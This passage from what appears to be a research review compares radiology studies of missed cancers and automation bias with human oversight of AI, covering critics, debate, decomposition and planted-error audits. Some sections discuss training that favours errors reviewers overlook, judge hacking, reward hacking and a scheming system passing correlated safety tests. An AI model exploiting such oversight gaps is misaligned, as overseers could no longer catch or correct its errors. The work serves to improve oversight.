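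Kunar then tested whether it helps to let people search before they see the boxes. When students could choose to see the boxes after giving a first answer, they did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than students who saw the boxes from the start (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In a second experiment, students always saw the boxes after their first answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant change in false alarms.

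Kunar recommends this last procedure, which American regulators already required for CAD. But the improvement came from images where the box marked the wrong place. Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so a student who mistook the marked spot for a cancer was counted as having found the real one. Their second answers took about half a second on average, which left little time for a new search. For cancers without a box, searching first made no significant difference.

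Searching first may also encourage people to rely on the prompts that follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew prompts would follow looked at less of the image during their first search than people who expected none.

The boxes might be the problem, since a bright outline is hard to ignore. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced them with a text message beside the mammogram. They ran four experiments with 36 to 39 students each, in which a tenth of the images contained a cancer. When the program suspected cancer, the message read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Some students saw only these warnings, while others also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" with the remaining images.

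Overall, students still missed more cancers when the program had failed to warn them. The difference was larger when every image carried a message, so an explicit all-clear seems to mislead people more than no message does. Students missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared on suspicious images and the others had no message. But when "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, students missed more of the cancers that had a warning than of those without one, and Patterson and Kunar cannot explain why. No group worked without messages, so the results compare ways of giving advice but do not show whether advice helped.

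If the same holds for code reviewers, an AI tool that comments only on suspicious lines may be safer than one that also labels the remaining files "no problems found".

### Counting the same evidence twice

In most of these studies, people trusted a machine too much when it was wrong. But *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists on average gave an AI too little weight and did not benefit from it. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an AI model trained on more than 220,000 X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the ROC curve.

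When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved toward those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but got worse when the AI was unsure. Information about the patient's history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

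log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

When someone combines the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio (how strongly the AI's prediction favours an abnormality) accounts for what that person already knows. The best-fitting model had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, and its likelihood ratio ignored the radiologist's own information. The radiologists thus gave the AI too little weight and wrongly treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

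An example shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose 10% of films are abnormal, and a certain shadow appears on 60% of abnormal films and 10% of normal ones. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the odds of abnormality by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, or a probability of 40%. An AI then raises an alert. If it responds only to the same shadow, the probability is still 40%. If it detects separate evidence of the same strength, the odds should rise by another factor of six, to 36:9, or a probability of 80%.

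| What the AI's alert is based on | Correct probability | Estimate if the alert counts in full as new evidence | Estimate if it counts as new evidence with a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Separate evidence | 80% | 80% | 52% |

Giving the AI a low weight limits the error from double counting, but it also underuses evidence that is new. The radiologist says 52% in both cases, which is too high in one and too low in the other.

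People who ignore the overlap can even change their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI normally gives films with this shadow a probability of 60%, but gives this film 30%. That is reassuring, because the AI must have rated the shadow less suspicious than usual. A radiologist who compares the 30% with the 10% of all films that are abnormal will take it as a warning and raise the estimate. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a middling probability, although correctly combining the AI's probability with their own reading would have lowered them.

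Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information (b > d), and call what they found "automation neglect". This doesn't contradict the experiments with wrong advice. Even a low weight moves a person towards an AI's error, and someone who combined the evidence perfectly would still sometimes follow wrong advice. The number of people who follow an AI's mistakes therefore doesn't show that they trust it too much unless it is compared with how much they gain from following the AI when it is right.

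Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For one common abnormality, even when a miss was very costly, the best policy involved a radiologist in only about half of the cases. This conclusion depends on their measure of accuracy, which compared estimates with the average opinion of five specialists. That measure has the same weakness as Yerushalmy's majority rule, so an AI that shared the specialists' blind spots would be scored as correct. Letting the AI handle its most confident cases alone would also remove the only person who might notice a confident mistake.

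### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI advice can help comes from the Swedish trial MASAI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The radiologists could also use the AI's output to help detect cancers.

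| | With AI support | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier report on the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. According to that report, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

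The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI support passed their test. The trial shows that AI support is unlikely to be much worse than two radiologists, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

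The rise in the catch rate was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so about one woman in 1,000 in the group without AI support probably still had an undetected cancer after two years. For some of these women, detection would have been overdiagnosis. The interpretation in the European position paper is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive, which suggests a real benefit.

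MASAI seems to conflict with the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which AI advice lowered the catch rate. This may be because advice pulls readers towards the AI's criterion. Radiologists caught 61% of the cancers when the women in the Al-Bazzaz study were originally screened. In the experiment, where half of the women had cancer, radiologists without AI caught 81%. The AI alone flagged 69%, so the same advice might have raised the catch rate in ordinary screening and lowered it in the experiment. However, MASAI used different software, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

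### How a workflow can gain while readers follow the AI's errors

MASAI did not measure how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. They may well have missed more of the cancers it scored low, and the programme could still have gained overall. Suppose a reader without AI catches 75% of the cancers that an AI would mark and 50% of those it would not. With the AI's advice, the reader catches 90% of the marked cancers but only 25% of the unmarked ones. Whether the advice helps then depends on how many cancers the AI marks:

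| | AI marks 80 of 100 cancers | AI marks 20 of 100 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without advice | 70 | 55 |
| Caught with advice | 77 | 38 |

When the AI marks 80 cancers, the reader finds 12 more of those and five fewer of the rest, so the total found rises from 70 to 77. The advice lowers the total only when the AI marks fewer than about 63. A programme that counted only the total would have no reason to suspect that the catch rate on unmarked cancers had halved.

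The sorting probably also helped, because a second radiologist read the examinations of the women most likely to have cancer. But it left any cancer the AI scored below 10 to a single radiologist. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, so the lower figure doesn't fairly measure the AI's skill. Still, cancers that two radiologists pass also tend to get lower scores from the AI.

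A screening programme can use AI to flag cancers that radiologists miss without letting a low AI score reassure them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. This takes more work than MASAI's method because every examination still needs two human readers.

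MASAI does not test selected errors, because cancers do not become more common when radiologists and software miss them. If reviewers use an AI adviser while they rate a model's outputs, training will favour errors that the adviser does not mark and the reviewers then approve. The share of errors that the adviser marks could fall from around the 80 in the example towards the 20, and advice that once helped reviewers would then make them worse. To test for this, researchers would have to train a model on the approval of reviewers who use an adviser, then measure how many of its remaining errors those reviewers catch with and without the adviser.

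## How tumours differ from errors shaped by training

A tumour's appearance does not depend on what radiologists overlook, but an AI system trained on raters' approval may learn to make the kinds of errors that raters overlook. This difference is the most obvious reason to doubt that radiology's figures apply to AI. Some other differences make AI errors easier to catch than tumours.

### Leftover cancers and new errors

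Screening does select cancers in one respect. A cancer that readers pass stays in the breast, and if it causes no symptoms, it will still be there at the next round. For *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, radiologists reviewed earlier "negative" screens of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They judged that 39 of the screens (19%) showed a clearly visible tumour, though at least two readers had passed each one. The share was 12% when they judged from the images alone, and reading a concentrated set of difficult cases may have made them more alert than usual.

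Missed cancers could build up from one screening round to the next. Suppose that 100 new cancers arise between rounds, that readers catch 90% of the 80 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones, and that missed cancers stay unchanged. After many rounds, readers would face about 89 easy and 100 hard cancers each time. They would catch 53% of these, compared with 76% of the new ones alone. Unlike false citations, real tumours become easier to notice over time, because they grow and show up more clearly or bring the patient to a doctor. The actual build-up of cancers must therefore be smaller.

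The mix of new cancers stays at 80 easy and 20 hard no matter how many hard ones readers miss, but training can change the mix of errors a model produces next. If that mix became 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones, the same readers would catch only 34% of them at first sight.

*Look how far we have come*, a review of an international training scheme for mammogram readers, reports that radiologists in different countries miss different cancers. Those in low-income countries had most trouble with small star-shaped masses and distorted tissue, missing 55 to 75% of them. In high-income countries, radiologists were more likely to miss well-defined masses and vague dense areas (31 to 37%). Missing well-defined masses does not cause more women in high-income countries to develop them. But if an AI system wrote the reports and learned from local radiologists' approval, each country's reports could come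 to contain more of the errors that its radiologists overlook.

Radiology's catch rates already include some cancers that earlier screening missed, but they still likely overestimate how often people would catch errors that survive training. The size of the overestimate depends on how much training changes the mix of errors, which nobody has measured.

### Whether an error ever comes to light

Follow-up and biopsy eventually reveal most missed cancers, and radiologists can then re-examine the old image knowing where to look. The reviewers in *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening* also recorded why each cancer was missed, for example because it was very small or lay in dense tissue.

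Some AI errors come to light quickly. A faulty program may crash within minutes of its release. But if a researcher wrongly concludes that an experiment on one model applies to another, nothing may ever visibly fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that scientists correct their mistakes well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well where they are hard to test, as in psychology and alignment research.

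Errors that are never discovered also inflate the measured catch rate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors and 10 of the other 40 are discovered later, the records will show 60 catches out of 70 known errors, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%. Some tumours missed at screening are never found either, but years of follow-up reveal many of the misses.

Many users of AI have no comparable follow-up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. If that evaluation is also the only record of errors, the errors people miss are never counted. Companies report how much AI-written code their staff review, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these totals don't show how many defects got through or whether the reviewers changed any decision.

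Radiology's figures probably overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in judgements that nobody can check later, because those reviewers have even less chance than radiologists to learn from their misses. The figures may underestimate how well reviewers would do with software that fails quickly and visibly.

### What there is to look for

Wu and Wolfe point out that radiologists know which unrelated diseases may appear on a scan and may have a routine for finding them. Even so, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a large breast tumour.

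No textbook lists all the ways a program or an argument can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle clues. The wording of a safety test might therefore reveal its purpose to the model being tested, through clues that no human reviewer would think to check for.

Some errors also have no single location. A writer might assume on page 3 that the participants in an experiment had never seen the test questions, and mention on page 20 that they came from a class that had practised them. Both sentences may look fine on their own. A reviewer has to remember the first when reading the second and notice that they conflict, and can miss this even after reading every line carefully. We can learn little about this kind of failure from research on how people search images, and the catch rates in that research are probably higher than reviewers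 would achieve on these errors.

Some reviewing tasks are more limited than reading a scan. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Each brief contained either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped or one from an earlier period. The reviewer could look up any line in the companies' published statements, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. A person who made all nine and did the arithmetic should catch nearly every error, so radiology's miss rates would be far too pessimistic for a task like this.

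### Who reviews, and with what tools

The Dutch radiologists studied by Coolen and colleagues each read at least 10,000 screening examinations a year, while the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment included students and had at most ten minutes per output. A paid rater with little training and time will probably catch a smaller share of errors than a radiologist would in a task of similar difficulty.

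An expert with good tools may do much better, partly because false alarms do less harm. A radiologist who acts on a faint suspicion may send a healthy woman for a biopsy. A code reviewer can act on one by running the program on another thousand inputs, which harms nobody and may take a minute. Code reviewers can therefore follow up much weaker suspicions than radiologists can, and can often find out immediately whether they were right.

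Tools help only if reviewers use them on the right things. Wen's programming evaluators could run the code on their own tests, yet they still accepted 48% of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a person involved in the process can still see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. Radiology's figures therefore probably overstate how well hurried raters would catch errors and understate how well experts would if they had time to test what they suspect.

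### X-rays made to look real

In March 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues on X-rays that AI systems had generated to look genuine. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries took part, and half of the 264 images were fake. The abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints, gives the results for each stage:

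| What the radiologists knew | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about fakes; they rated image quality and gave diagnoses | 77 real, 77 made with GPT-4o | 7 of 17 radiologists (41%) noticed that some images were AI-generated |
| Some images were fake | The same 154 | 75% of images classified correctly |
| Some images were fake | 55 real, 55 made with RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator | 70% of images classified correctly |

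The warning probably helped, since ten of the 17 radiologists had volunteered nothing about a set in which half the images were fake. The study does not show by how much, because the 41% detection figure from before the warning is a share of radiologists, while the 75% from after it is a share of images. Guessing would also have been right half the time in the later stages.

Identifying a fake X-ray also differs from finding an error, because a fake image of a broken hand can show the fracture perfectly well, and a radiologist who reports the fracture has read the image correctly. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that diagnoses were about 92% accurate for real and fake images alike. The radiologists' difficulty was in telling where the images came from. The researchers also didn't train the generators on the radiologists' answers, so the fakes had not gone through the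 kind of selection that RLHF may produce. Many had recognisable flaws. Hall (2026), *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, lists overly smooth bone as the most common, noted in 47% of cases. Training a generator on radiologists' answers would probably remove such flaws first.

Radiologists missed more of the newer fakes, but most of the difference may come from the criterion. In the earlier study, they missed one fake in five, according to a comment by Tordjman that Hall quotes. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists missed 55% of fakes from two more recent image models. However, they called only 7.6% of real films fake. Tordjman's radiologists did so for about 30%, as their catch rate of 80% and overall accuracy of 75% imply. In the two-curve model used earlier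 for prevalence, both results give a d′ of 1.3 to 1.4.

The radiologists caught only 34% of the fakes when the image models added disease to a real, normal X-ray, compared with 56% when the models worked from a text description alone. Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the X-ray-based fakes that he or she had missed, each beside a real film of the same disease. The radiologists now picked out the fake 82% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, they probably recognised about 60% of the fakes and guessed the rest. Comparison with a real film exposed many of the fakes they had missed, but a reviewer of AI-written research seldom has a correct version to compare with the doubtful one.

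### Testing a fresh group of reviewers

A more direct test would select the errors that one group of reviewers misses and give them to another group. A breast imaging study by van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, came close to this. The researchers selected 11 cancers that an AI system had flagged and at least one radiologist had not, drawn from earlier studies in which 39 radiologists had read 1,829 examinations. Fourteen radiologists then examined them in a new online study. They saw no lesion in 16% of readings, rated 33% as very likely to be cancer and were uncertain about 40%. They therefore caught the cancer in a third of readings, or in nearly three-quarters if "uncertain" counts as a catch.

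The selection was weak, because a cancer could be included if just one radiologist had missed it earlier, even if everyone else had caught it. The radiologists also knew that the cases were probably difficult. The set contained no normal images, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, and it excluded any cancer that both the radiologists and the AI had missed.

An experiment on AI errors could avoid these problems:

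1. Researchers collect a model's outputs on tasks where they can establish the truth without relying on the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources: tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, and finished research projects too recent for the model to have learned about.
2. They divide reviewers from the same pool into two groups at random. The first group reviews everything, and the researchers select the errors that most of its members miss.
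3. The second group reviews the whole collection, with the selected errors scattered thinly among correct outputs and no hint that any are special.
4. The researchers compare the second group's catch rate on the selected errors with its catch rate on all errors.

The lack of hints matters because *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* acknowledges that a panel review with every image available gives the highest count of missed cancers. The fresh group also matters, because the first group scored low on the selected errors partly by chance.

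If each error is either easy for everyone or hard for everyone, as in the earlier example of repeated reviews, a new reviewer would catch 76% of all errors but only 43% of those that one person had missed and 21% of those that three had missed. If reviewers missed errors independently of one another, the figure would be 76% in all three cases. Real reviewers will probably fall in between.

Existing readings could supply the radiology half of the comparison. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* used readings by 20 radiologists from China and 16 from Australia of the same 60 mammograms, which contained 21 cancers. When the two views of each cancer are counted separately, three of the Chinese radiologists missed the easiest and all 20 missed the hardest. Among the Australians, the range was from one to all 16. Researchers could split each group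 in half at random, select the cancers that most of one half missed, and check how often the other half missed them. Selecting with the Chinese readings and testing with the Australian ones would show how much a different background helps. With only 21 cancers the answer would be rough, but self-assessment schemes with hundreds of readers could provide a better one.

Selecting errors from a fixed collection imitates the effect of repeated screening on cancers, but not the effect of training on a model. The researchers would therefore also train the same model on the first group's approval, find its remaining errors by the same independent check, and mix these into the second group's work. If the second group caught these errors about as often as the original errors that one member of the first group had missed, then a second radiologist's catch rate on cancers the first one missed would be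 a reasonable guide to how often people catch errors that survive training. If the second group caught far fewer, even that rate would be too optimistic.

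## What the evidence implies for scalable oversight designs

If people miss a larger share of the errors that survive training, a design that helps them find more of the easy errors will do little good. Designs should instead be judged by whether they raise the catch rate on errors that reviewers already miss. In the earlier example, one review of 100 errors leaves 24, eight easy and 16 hard. A second review by an equally good person leaves 13.6. Any design that costs more than a second review should leave fewer than that.

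Most of the proposed designs resemble something from radiology:

| Design | Closest parallel in radiology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers of the same kind | Double reading | New reviewers miss many of the same errors |
| AI critics that point to possible flaws | Computer-aided detection | Reviewers may relax about whatever the critic leaves unmarked |
| Debate between AI systems | Arbitration | The judge may reject a correct objection |
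| Splitting a task into smaller questions | A list of diseases to look for | Someone still has to combine the answers |
| Planted errors | Old cancers inserted into a clinic's work | They measure only the kinds of error that someone planted |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Blinded second reading | It prevents copying but adds no new information |
| Assigning each case to a person or an AI alone | Letting software handle its most confident cases | Nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes |

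### More reviewers of the same kind

The benefit of adding reviewers depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three people separately review the original 100 errors, each catching 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, as before.

| Rule | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Three reviewers, one objection is enough | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
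| Three reviewers, two must object | 2.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |

A majority vote misses more hard errors than a single reviewer does, because most reviewers overlook them and outvote the one who doesn't. The total number of missed errors still falls from 24 to 20, so the vote looks like an improvement to anyone who doesn't count hard errors separately. Acting on every objection avoids this problem but causes more false alarms, as it did in the Dutch screening programme.

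Shared errors seriously weaken juries of AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among jurors from the same model family, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev, a specialised judge, made 83 confident errors on items that several language models also judged. In 82 of these cases, the median verdict of three of those models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may be mistaken, since so many judges disagreed with them, but a jury would not have corrected the remaining errors.

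An AI model's errors overlap less with people's than with another AI model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people answer 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in AI oversight, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Errors by human panels and AI models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A person therefore adds more to an AI reviewer than a second AI does, at least on these questions.

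### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible flaws in the work, and a person decides which are real. Unlike the marks on a mammogram, the critic's objections can come with reasons.

AI critics find errors that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some noted that an AI had raised an important problem that every human reviewer had missed. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI paper reviewers, found that some systems caught more critical flaws than human reviewers did. Depending on the system, about 4% to 16% of the flaws it reported were invented, though all of the invented flaws were minor.

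Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and comments. The narrator of one biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 participants had accepted the explanation, but the AI pointed out the mistake. Across the videos, the participants' average error against reference scores on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 alone to 0.73 with the AI. Some of this improvement could come from scoring the videos a second time. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller (0.05 to 0.10) against references based only on the participants' first scores.

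In the running example, suppose a critic marks two-thirds of the 16 hard errors left by the first review. If the reviewer accepts 80% of those marks and catches unmarked hard errors at the usual 20%, the catch rate on hard errors rises to 60%. A critic with the reviewer's own blind spots would mark only easy errors:

| Second review | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
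| No critic | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Critic marks two-thirds of the hard errors | 0.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Critic marks only the easy errors | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| The same, and the reviewer relaxes about unmarked passages | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The third critic is a little better than none, because the reviewer now catches every easy error. In the last row, the catch rate on hard errors falls from 20% to 12%, and the review leaves more errors than it would without the critic.

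Shi and colleagues observed about the same fall as that 40% when an AI helped people answer questions. Some raters chose from up to three answers that Sonnet had written, each with a short justification. Others worked through a list of subtasks that Gemini had drawn up and partly filled in.

| | Unassisted panels | Panels with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where Sonnet alone was wrong (candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
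| Correct where Gemini alone was wrong (subtasks) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Correct on all questions (candidate answers) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct on all questions (subtasks) | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the panels did better where the models were right. That is a poor exchange for oversight, because an overseer adds something only by correcting the model when it is wrong. The panels also recognised fewer unsafe plans with help (81% with candidate answers and 85% with subtasks) than without it (90%). Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

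The right answer was often among the candidates the raters saw. On a set of questions about deception, when the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, only 11% of raters who picked a candidate chose the right one, which is worse than chance. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't just deferring to it. More likely, the answer Sonnet ranked first also appealed to people.

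A critic can also give a reviewer questions to investigate instead of objections. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 hard questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and had about 20 minutes for online research. Half of the freelancers also received up to six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those who received the questions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer would have been slightly more accurate than either group.

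The questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would steer a layperson's research in a useful direction. But in every case where GPT-4 was wrong, the experts found at least one question that seemed likely to lead towards the right answer, so a useful question among several useless ones was evidently not enough.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, debate could expose errors selected to evade detection, because a debater wins by pointing out the flaw that the judge would otherwise miss.

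Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a trial with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half of them started with a false belief about it. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong statement half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

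Debate clearly improved people's judgments, although their final accuracy was still not far above the 50% they would have reached by guessing. It is less clear that debate helped more than the adviser did, because the groups started from different levels, and with about 100 people in each, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

Combining several judges added little. When Carro and colleagues turned individual answers into majority votes, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for individuals. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate and answer again did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

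An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half of the time is also easy to beat. A real system may be right far more often, and an oversight method would then have to do better than accepting whatever the system says. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly on its own. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate, and everyone could then question the model freely.

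Participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model, which was right 75% of the time. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong (38%). Together with their overall accuracy, this implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because the model's correct answers were three times as common as its wrong ones, participants lost about 100 correct answers and gained only 72.

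Some of the 72 catches depended little on checking. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work against a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

Participants who had read both arguments caught significantly more of the model's errors than the others did, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference was not significant. The result on the model's errors is still the most encouraging human result for debate here, because those are the errors that oversight needs to catch.

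A debate can also fail if someone raises the right objection and the judge rejects it. Dutch radiologists rejected 28 of the 64 cancers that only the radiographers had noticed. If a debater pointed out all 16 hard errors in the example and the judge accepted 56% of the objections, as those radiologists did, 7.8 errors would remain in total, not many more than with the good critic.

Debaters may also learn during training which false arguments a judge believes, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) than ordinary training on AI feedback. So debate may reduce, but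 not eliminate, selection for errors that judges overlook.

Replacing the human judge with an AI is cheaper but less dependable. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Deliberation did not improve panels of seven copies of Sonnet, but panels of seven varied models rose from 58% to 64%. The varied panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

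### Smaller questions and correlated answers

Decomposition replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. A reviewer who can't tell whether a safety assessment is sound may still be able to check whether an experiment ran as described and whether its data support the stated result. The best parallel in medical image reading is the list of possible diseases that led radiologists to find the breast tumour.

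Smaller questions help less if the AI also answers them. In the subtask method of Shi and colleagues, the AI was meant to leave the subtasks it was unsure of to the person. On one set of questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were again mostly reviewing the AI's answers, in smaller pieces.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using decomposition or debate for overall safety assessments. First, some of the smaller questions will still need judgement. They accept that decomposition is useful as long as each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but consider it unknown how often that is true. Second, existing protocols have no good way to recombine answers that are probabilities and depend on one another.

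A numerical version of the earlier example of ten results shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose a new AI system is as likely to be scheming as not, and researchers run ten tests that all give reassuring results. Each test always gives a reassuring result if the system is not scheming, and does so half the time if it is. If the tests are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

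Now suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every test gives a reassuring result whatever the system is doing. The probability of scheming is then

(0.9 × 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

The ten results are the same, but the risk is about 90 times higher. A reviewer could check each test separately, find nothing wrong and still put the risk at 0.1%. A debater could help by naming the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely it is to be false, and nearly all of the remaining risk depends on that probability.

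Theorists have made progress on the related problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with guarantees that hold in the worst case, whereas those of an earlier solution by Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold on average. Both solutions cover sufficiently stable problems, roughly those in which small changes to the individual judgements do not change the final answer. This is at best a partial reply to Bowkis and colleagues. The guarantee tolerates small errors of judgement, but in the example one mistaken judgement about the shared assumption changes the risk from 0.1% to 9%.

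Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different approach, in which an AI agent periodically condenses a large body of research into a few new results, chosen so that a separate agent can predict the original papers' conclusions from them. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer dependencies to track. However, the condensed results could still inherit an assumption that the whole body of research shares.

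### Planted errors

Planting known errors in the work a reviewer checks shows what fraction of them the reviewer catches, which a count of real catches can't show. But the result depends heavily on which errors are planted.

In the running example, the first reviewer catches 76 real errors, 72 of them easy and four hard, and misses 24. Suppose a manager has also planted 50 easy errors, of which the reviewer catches 45. From this 90% catch rate, the manager would estimate that there were 76/0.9, or about 84, real errors, and that eight remain. If half of the planted errors had been hard, the reviewer would have caught 55% of them, and the manager would have estimated that 62 remained.

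The totals are right only when easy and hard errors are estimated separately. Catching 72 easy errors at a 90% catch rate implies 80 in total, and catching 4 hard ones at a 20% rate implies 20. Auditors should therefore report a catch rate for each kind of error. Even then, they cannot count a kind that nobody thought to plant and that reviewers never notice.

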